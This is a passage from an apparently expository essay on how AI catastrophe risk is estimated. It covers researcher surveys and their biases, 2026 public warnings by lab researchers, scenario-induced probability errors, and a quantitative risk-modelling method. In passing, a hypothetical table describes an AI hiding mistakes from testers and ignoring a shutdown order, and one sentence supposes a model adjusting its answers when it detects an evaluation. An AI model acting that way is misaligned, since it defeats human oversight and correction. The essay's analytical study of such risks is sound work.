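A much larger group never opened the survey. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents gave at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents. A nine-point difference is entirely possible, so the exact median is uncertain. The broader finding is much less sensitive to non-response. Even if every non-respondent considered the danger negligible, more than 1,500 published AI researchers would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

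Asking non-respondents directly has drawn few replies. In an early survey, published in 2016 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom heard from one conference speaker who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Three did, and all of them expected human-level AI sooner than the average for their group, the opposite of what the organisers had feared. In 2024 Grace gave people a link to explain why they weren't taking part, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of the 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, including campaigns to slow down AI. Grace suggests paying some people far more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ, which would be a better test than either of these attempts.

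### Anonymous surveys and public estimates

Even people who answer may not say what they think. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group known for its pessimism, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity does too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them want. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

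A reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates found that the new figures ranked around fourth highest, which was surprising because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suggested that people were giving lower figures in public because scientists sound sober when they call a risk small but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it likely. Some may also fear causing a panic or encouraging a race to build AI. Another reader had noticed giving lower numbers than usual to people who might be put off by high ones.

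But three earlier anonymous surveys didn't produce high figures, which suggests that anonymity wasn't the main reason. The 2020 survey of safety researchers had a median of only 10%, even though it also counted catastrophes from war and misuse. The answer format may have contributed to the difference. The 2020 questionnaire had a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers look normal, while Bensinger's respondents could enter any number.

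The mix of respondents also differed. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Those five gave a mean answer of 80% to the second question. Without them, the overall mean would still be about 35%, so they explain only part of the gap. Others may have been at MIRI without saying so, but the 22 people who named a different employer had a mean of 28%.

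Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the phrase "drastically less", because a broader reading of it means a higher probability. One respondent wasn't sure whether it covered a wonderful future that could have been even better, and tried to answer somewhere between the two readings. Bensinger would count a permanent loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of it.

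Anonymity may well lead to somewhat higher answers, but this survey can't show by how much. To measure the difference, someone would have to ask the same people the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Safety organisations find it easier to raise money if donors think the danger is great. AI companies can benefit from alarm too, because technology that might cause a catastrophe sounds powerful, and strict rules may hurt their smaller rivals more. But companies also need customers and investors to feel safe, and governments not to interfere. A company's interests could therefore push an employee's estimate of the risk up or down.

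In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. After rounding, 0% of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those at universities. These differences may reflect loyalty to an employer or just different work. Grace and colleagues found the same median estimate of extinction risk in industry and academia, so any effects of company interests on these researchers' estimates must roughly cancel out.

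Both surveys reached relatively few people in industry, and probably even fewer at the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could make these researchers even harder to hear from.

### The September 2026 warnings

Some insiders have given their views outside surveys. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. This goes only slightly against their employers' short-term interests. The signatories want the option to slow down, and it would apply to every company, so none would fall behind its rivals.

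On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity within this decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

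Other researchers soon gave their own views. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The figures below come from Axios, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

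| Researcher | Chance of human extinction | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Ten years | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None reported | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

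Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But telling investors that a company can't yet control its future product is an odd way to sell shares, and it gives politicians a reason to intervene. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. The marketing theory also doesn't explain why Coxon would attack both former employers on the way out, or why a researcher at a competitor would give a similar figure. This is good evidence that the people who gave the estimates were sincere, though it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate.

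The posts are much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. A colleague who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to join in, and might have looked callous for doing so. The speakers were also responding to one another, so four high numbers in one month aren't independent. The visible estimates are higher when less worried researchers stay silent. According to Coxon, executives also use softer language in the press, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

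Opinion in the wider field may have moved as well. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to measure any change, because someone can favour a pause on the most advanced systems and still want AI in general to progress quickly.

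### Scenarios people keep to themselves

Some researchers have a worst-case scenario in mind but refuse to describe it. One forum user, responding to a complaint that nobody explains how AI would kill everyone, stayed silent because they didn't want the ideas to circulate, didn't want more people thinking about them at the moment, and didn't want them in AI training data. An attacker might copy a published plan for spreading a disease, and a future AI system might learn from a published plan for evading its overseers.

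If researchers hold back the plans they consider most workable, published lists contain too many scenarios that are vague or impractical. A critic who reads only these weaker examples may conclude that AI catastrophes are far-fetched. Withholding plans also lets errors in them go uncorrected, because a biologist who might spot an unworkable step in five minutes never sees them.

Secrecy affects probabilities differently, because people can include a secret scenario in their overall estimate without describing it. Someone might give AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe but publish scenarios that account for only 4 percentage points of it. An analyst who adds up the published scenarios would miss the other 6. A survey could reduce this problem by asking respondents how much of their estimate comes from scenarios they would rather not describe. The analyst could then put that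 share under "other scenarios", but without the details, no one could check the estimate or plan for those scenarios.

### People outside the field

Most AI catastrophes would involve hospitals, power grids, armies or food supplies, but the large surveys mainly reach people who write AI papers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's future. Historians of failed states, emergency planners and public health officials know more than AI researchers about how societies break down and recover.

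Even within the field, the mix of respondents affects which dangers come up. In the UCL survey, 81% of respondents were men. Bias was the main worry for 8% of women and 4% of men, so equal numbers of each would have raised its overall share from 4.5% to about 6%. That change is modest, but people from entirely different professions could differ much more.

It isn't clear whether surveying people from outside AI would make the results more alarming. An AI researcher might describe a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid for a week. A grid engineer might object that the attack would destroy transformers that take a year to replace, or that crews could restore most of the supply by hand within a day.

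Outsiders may also be overconfident. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. The grid engineer could be right about the transformers and still badly misjudge what an AI system can do. Having the engineer and the researchers work through the same written scenario, each correcting the steps they know best, would therefore be more useful than including the engineer's overall probability in the researchers' average.

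## How imagining a scenario changes its estimated probability

Working through a written scenario can correct its mistakes, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. The experiments below tested students, professional forecasters, car mechanics and doctors. Applying the results to AI experts is an inference, but it seems reasonable because the professionals made much the same errors as the students.

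### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory considered it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Some also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no difference.

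In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Later experiments had similar results when people imagined winning a contest or getting arrested.

Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, in which people consider an event likely if they can easily imagine it or remember examples. The heuristic often works, because common events are easier to remember, but it leads people to overestimate dramatic ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which people estimated how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, but strokes killed about 11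 times as many. Two newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the error, since editors also print what readers already care about.

If AI experts use the same rule of thumb, they may overrate the probability of a killer pathogen compared with a slow decline of institutions, which is harder to picture. Talking about a danger could also make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues note that leading researchers in genetic engineering won praise at first for telling the public about the remote risk of contamination by new organisms, but soon regretted it. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

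### Adding a cause to an outcome

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both this would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though the second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events includes a suspension.

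Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), and they found it for other events too. The table shows geometric means, a type of average that limits the influence of very high answers. The flood estimates come from 245 students and the others from the forecasters.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for the cause and the outcome |
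|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who thinks about a big drop in consumption will think of higher prices anyway. They also tested the effect of a less obvious cause. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding also gave a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did.

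Mentioning a cause tends to raise people's estimate of an outcome when the cause explains the outcome, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind immediately. A good story about AI takeover contains many such causes. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people start from the conditional probability of a suspension of diplomatic relations given a Soviet invasion of Poland, and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance that no invasion happens.

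Each forecaster saw only one version of the question. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* considers this a strength, because the first group can't have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The essay then applies the result to futurists who add details to their predictions. Another possible explanation is that the second group learned of a route to a suspension that the first group had not considered, in which case 0.14% may have been too low and 0.47% about right. Neither event happened in 1983, which is compatible with both estimates.

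This defence fails when the same person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second, which is wrong. In a second group, asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of another, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks therefore accounted for much of the error.

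### Why a longer story is less likely

A story can be unlikely even if a reader finds every step convincing. If a reader gives each step of an invented scenario an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario falls with each added step.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A company puts AI in charge of its research | 80% |
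| The AI learns to hide its mistakes from testers | 64% |
| The company sells the AI to power grids and hospitals | 51% |
| Staff forget how to work without it | 41% |
| The AI ignores an order to shut down | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵). Adding a convincing sixth step, also 80% likely, would lower that to about 26%.

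People find such calculations hard even without a story. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed participants sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. Fewer than half of the participants consistently gave an answer no higher than the chance of the least likely spinner stopping on black, and the group greatly overestimated the probabilities. Some participants read that the spinners stood for a leak from a waste site, exposure to the chemicals and illness, a sequence structured much like a threat model.

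Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If someone divides the story above into ten steps, each must be more likely than before, about 89% on average, for the total to stay at 33%. A sceptic who still gives every step 80% gets a total of about 11% without any new reason for doubt. The 33% also applies only to this story. The AI could ignore a shutdown order in other ways, so the probability of that outcome is higher.

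Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios also favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If an AI company's safety plan can fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, the same as for the five-step story. But a writer can't easily turn 20 unlikely failures into one plot, and a respondent who considers them one at a time may dismiss each one.

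### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks down a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one to test whether people notice missing causes. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to divide the delays among the causes in the diagram. Some students saw the full diagram, which had six named causes, such as a weak battery, and "all other problems". Others saw a diagram with only three named causes and the same catch-all.

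If people allowed for the missing causes, they would increase "other" by the share those causes had in the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues report the results, including for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing causes | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing causes | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
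| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students and mechanics gave most of the removed causes' share to the causes still in the diagram. For the students in the first row, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the two groups of students moved 16% and 28%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which is slightly harsh given these figures. But only 29 mechanics took part, so chance may explain the difference.

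Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when it was split into two branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short list can therefore distort both the share given to each scenario and the estimate of the total risk. If AI experts react in the same way, the 20% that safety researchers gave to "other scenarios" in 2020 was probably too low.

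### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a single explanation for many of these findings. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support s(A), meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, compared with an alternative B, is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

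The theory's other main assumption is that describing something in parts usually increases its support. For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" covers the same deaths as "homicide", but people tend to judge it more likely. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives two possible reasons. Listing the parts may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or draw their attention to cases they already knew about.

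Suppose an expert is asked to assume that AI has caused a catastrophe and to estimate the probability that the cause was misuse. Support is 2 for misuse and 3 for other causes, so the expert gives misuse 2/5, or 40%. The organisers then replace "misuse" with three entries: a terrorist releases a pathogen (support 1.2), criminals shut down power grids (0.8), and a dictator uses AI to stay in power forever (1.0). Support for misuse now totals 3, so the expert's estimate rises to 3/6, or 50%.

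| How the list describes the causes | Support for misuse | Support for other causes | Share for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry each | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Misuse in three entries | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Other causes in three entries | 2 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Three entries each | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |

The share for misuse varies by 19 percentage points, although the expert has no new evidence. In the last row, the share returns to 40% because the extra detail increases the support on both sides by half. In practice, the two increases will rarely be equal.

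The 2020 survey of safety researchers had a similar imbalance, with three entries for misaligned AI but only one each for misuse and war. The layout of the list may therefore account for part of the 50% that the typical respondent gave to misaligned AI. The respondents were specialists who knew these scenarios, which could have made them less sensitive to the layout, but the mechanics were affected despite their expertise.

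### Evidence from doctors

Doctors' probability estimates also change when more possibilities are named. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis.

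When doctors saw a short list of possible diagnoses, they gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, although together they covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the short list. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors' answers had to add up to 100%, as organisers of AI surveys often require, but this rule did not prevent the bias.

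When people estimate the probability of each possible outcome separately, their estimates can also add up to something other than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
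| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only one of these can happen, so the total should be 100%. When medical students considered only whether the man would survive his hospital stay, one group put the chance of survival at 78% and another put the chance of death at 21%, a total of 99%. People overestimate the chance of an outcome they are considering when its alternatives are unspecified, but with only two outcomes the alternative is obvious.

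The list of possibilities can affect decisions too. In another experiment, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious illnesses.

Evidence that fits several possibilities can push their total probability even further above 100%. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people to estimate how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. All but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher for courses that suit most social scientists, such as statistics, than for less typical ones, such as modern physics.

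News about AI could work like the statistics course. If a company announces a model that is better at almost everything, an expert may raise separate estimates for an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack and an AI takeover. But if the expert is told to assume that a catastrophe has happened and to estimate how likely each of these is to be the main cause, the three estimates can't all rise unless the estimate for some other cause falls.

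### Political experts and their scenarios

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect professional political forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports asking experts to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then break them down into more specific scenarios. The more they elaborated, the more likely many of the futures seemed to them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

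Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more than the hedgehogs'. This makes sense, because someone who can see how almost any future might come about will find more futures plausible, while hedgehogs reject scenarios that contradict their big idea.

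Giving more weight to AI survey respondents with good forecasting records may not remove the bias that comes from imagining a scenario. An accurate forecaster who writes stories about AI catastrophe could be more affected than a colleague who rarely changes their mind. Recording each person's estimate before the exercise would at least show how much it changed.

### When describing a scenario helps

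Sometimes people should raise their estimate after hearing a scenario, because their earlier estimate was too low. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Robert Kates on people who live on flood plains. These residents seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods, and they had trouble imagining floods that had never happened. Similarly, people bought more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and less as memories faded. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so experts who rely on experience alone might also underestimate the danger.

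Engineers can miss dangers too. In 1975, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama because cables for the separate systems ran close together. Someone who had written a scenario about a fire there might have noticed the problem and raised their estimate of the probability of a serious accident. The higher estimate would have been justified, because anyone could have checked where the cables ran.

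I think the most useful test of whether a scenario has improved an estimate is whether it reveals a weakness that people can check, such as a shutdown system that depends on the AI it is supposed to stop. A higher estimate may be justified if it does, but the estimate shouldn't rise if the scenario only adds names, dates and vivid details to a danger that was already well known, as a long story like *AI 2027* can do in places.

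Considering the opposite outcome can also make people less overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose which of two causes of death they thought was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, instead of the 99% that those odds imply. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people judged their own accuracy more realistically after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons in favour of the answer didn't help.

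Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors divide the alternatives to a specific diagnosis into equally specific diagnoses, rather than group them as "anything else". Similarly, an AI expert who has just read a detailed takeover story could read an equally detailed one in which engineers notice the problem and fix it. Reading five different takeover stories would probably not have the same effect, since all of them make a takeover easier to imagine.

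The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many men out of a given number belong to each group. A survey could therefore ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe, and in how many of those the cause is a pathogen. The improvement may be smaller, though, because possible futures, unlike men in a health survey, are not real things that can be counted.

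### How well the findings hold up

Researchers have repeatedly found both the conjunction fallacy and the effect of dividing a possibility into parts, although they still disagree about the causes. Some argue that part of the conjunction fallacy comes from how people understand words such as "probability". Koehler and colleagues cite studies in which doctors and options traders gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Fischhoff and colleagues' finding about missing causes held up in a second study by the same team and among the mechanics.

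Support theory is less well established than the experiments behind it. It predicts that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, as they nearly did for the heart patient. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and proposed a revised theory in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that describing an event through unusual examples can even lower its estimated probability. Illustrating "AI takeover" only with killer robots and paperclips might therefore make it seem less likely.

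Easily imagined examples also affect judgments outside forecasting. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

AI experts often know a survey's scenarios well, so a list may remind them of less than it would remind a student. But they have less experience to help them correct a misleading list than the mechanics had, because the mechanics had seen plenty of cars that wouldn't start and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Survey organisers could measure the effect by giving half of their respondents a single entry for misaligned AI and the other half three entries. If the total shares for misaligned AI differed by ten percentage points, users of the results would know that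 at least that much depends on the wording.

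## How scenarios are used in a formal risk assessment

Before a bank can do much with a survey answer such as "scammers with AI", it needs to know roughly how much money its customers could lose, how much of the loss would be due to AI, and which safeguard would reduce it most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps for turning a scenario into these estimates. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and has tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

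For attacks by people, the method multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first three give the expected number of successful attacks, which replaces the probability in a risk triplet. The fourth is the damage.

### From a survey answer to a scenario with steps

There are too many possible attacks to model them all. Murray and colleagues classify attacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They drop unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military network, and favour those with a history of real incidents. Among these, they look for scenarios in which AI would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or make a new kind of attack possible.

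Favouring past incidents makes sense for the next 12 months, the period the team is considering, but less so for worst cases that have never happened. Surveys could help identify these cases, because respondents can name dangers that have no precedent.

"Scammers with AI" doesn't specify a target or method, so the analyst has to choose them. In one version, criminal groups trick employees of small companies into sending money to the wrong account. The analyst then divides the attack into steps small enough for an expert to estimate the probability of each. Two steps may be enough: an employee believes the request, and the bank neither blocks the payment nor recovers the money.

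Adding more steps to the model would reveal more places to intervene, but it can make the estimate worse. Experts may picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that could never happen. A detailed model also leaves out ways the attack could succeed that an expert making one broad estimate might have included. Modellers usually add a "leak" term, a small probability for everything the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, which has the same effect as leaving "other scenarios" off a survey's list.

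### Harm without AI, and the difference AI makes

The next step is to estimate the harm without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and the judgement of specialists. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, the team sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting three false figures doesn't prove that the other nine were right.

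Experts can use the long record of fraud to estimate its baseline risk without AI. An AI takeover couldn't happen without AI, so they would have to estimate the entire risk with no comparable events to start from.

Murray and colleagues estimate the difference AI makes using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. They rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose it is the hardest task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and to estimate the chance that criminals using that model would complete a given step. The answers form a curve that links test results to risk, so analysts can estimate the effect of a new model without asking the experts again.

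The curve is useful only while models of different ability get different scores on the benchmark. Once every leading model solves nearly all the tasks, a much more capable successor gets the same risk estimate as its predecessor.

### The IDEA protocol

The experts' estimates come from a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
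2. The experts discuss their estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Murray and colleagues ask for all four to reduce overconfidence. They also give the experts practice questions and bring in skilled forecasters to challenge their reasoning.

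IDEA is a modified Delphi study in which the experts talk to one another directly, so they give up the protection of anonymity but can question one another's answers. Suppose one expert thinks employees would believe 3% of fraudulent requests, and another says 12%. In the discussion, they discover that the second expert was counting every request that gets a reply, including replies from suspicious employees. The second expert may then lower the estimate to 4% without changing their mind about how gullible employees are.

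### Working out the fraud scenario

The table uses invented numbers for a country with many small companies. The last column shows how the total yearly loss changes if one input moves across its plausible range while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range | Yearly loss across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | 200 to 400 | $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion |
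| Attempts per group per year | 5,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 to 60,000 | $0.45 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Chance that an employee believes the request | 2% | 3% | 2% to 5% | $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion |
| Chance that the bank fails to stop or recover the payment | 40% | 40% | 30% to 50% | $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion |
| Loss per success | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 | $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion |

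The best guesses give these totals:

Without AI: 200 × 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × $25,000 = $200 million

With AI: 300 × 15,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 × $25,000 = $1.35 billion

AI therefore adds $1.15 billion a year to the loss. The increase in attempts has the largest effect. It triples the loss, while more groups and more convincing requests together multiply it by only 2.25. The experts are also least sure about the number of attempts, so better data on it would improve the estimate more than better data on any other input.

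The most uncertain input isn't necessarily the best one to target. If a rule that delays large payments cut the bank's failure rate from 40% to 20%, it would halve the loss, whether each group makes 5,000 attempts or 60,000. A government could adopt such a rule before experts agree on the number of attempts, the input they disagree about most.

Multiplying best guesses also understates the expected loss, because some of the ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

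mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

For the number of attempts, the formula gives (5,000 + 60,000 + 60,000) / 6, or about 20,800, well above the best guess of 15,000. If all five inputs vary independently, applying the formula to each of them raises the expected loss from $1.35 billion to $2.1 billion.

Analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of possible totals. A computer picks a random value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If 8% of the runs produced a loss above $5 billion, the estimated chance of such a loss would be 8%. Murray and colleagues take all the inputs for a run from the same expert, chosen at random. This keeps each expert's answers consistent and preserves disagreement that an average would hide.

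The simulation still treats some linked inputs as independent. If AI makes fraud more profitable, for instance, more groups will probably take it up, but the method doesn't model this link. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the full variety of outcomes. The method therefore probably understates the risk when a few rare events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. This is a serious limitation for worst-case scenarios, which are nearly always rare events.

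### What makes the method hard to use

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to develop the SaferAI method, so the doubts raised in the paper come from people who want such models to succeed.

The workshop participants noted that few people know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. A virologist may not know what the latest models can do, and an AI researcher may not know which step in making a pathogen is difficult. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, which has more in common with AI. Jackson and colleagues expect it to ease as more specialists learn how AI works in practice.

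The few people who qualify must also spend a lot of time on the work. A scenario with 20 uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability requires 100 estimates of four numbers each, and under IDEA the experts make each estimate twice. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

The researchers therefore tried using an AI model in place of experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences, and averaged the answers. When they based the estimates on two benchmarks for similar abilities, the estimated effects of AI differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. The model's estimates also closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is weak support because the other group disagreed.

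Jackson and colleagues regard AI substitutes as promising but unproven for this purpose, because nobody has compared their estimates with actual outcomes. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular, and some future model might detect the purpose of the questions and adjust its answers. Good human forecasters could be another partial substitute, but the workshop did not settle whether they can judge technical questions such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

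Even a perfect model of a few scenarios covers only part of the danger. Participants suggested that many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on total risk, which are good enough for some decisions. If fraud alone could cost $2.1 billion, a government has reason to act, whatever the other scenarios would add. But a lower bound can't show that a product is safe, because the missing scenarios might push the total over the acceptable limit.

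Dependencies between inputs add further difficulty, because the number of pairs that might be linked grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. These links matter because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others, but estimating each link introduces new guesses. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect risk models and comparing their results. Two models may estimate different yearly losses and still rank the same safeguard first, and that ranking is often all a decision-maker needs.

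### The reasonable worst case

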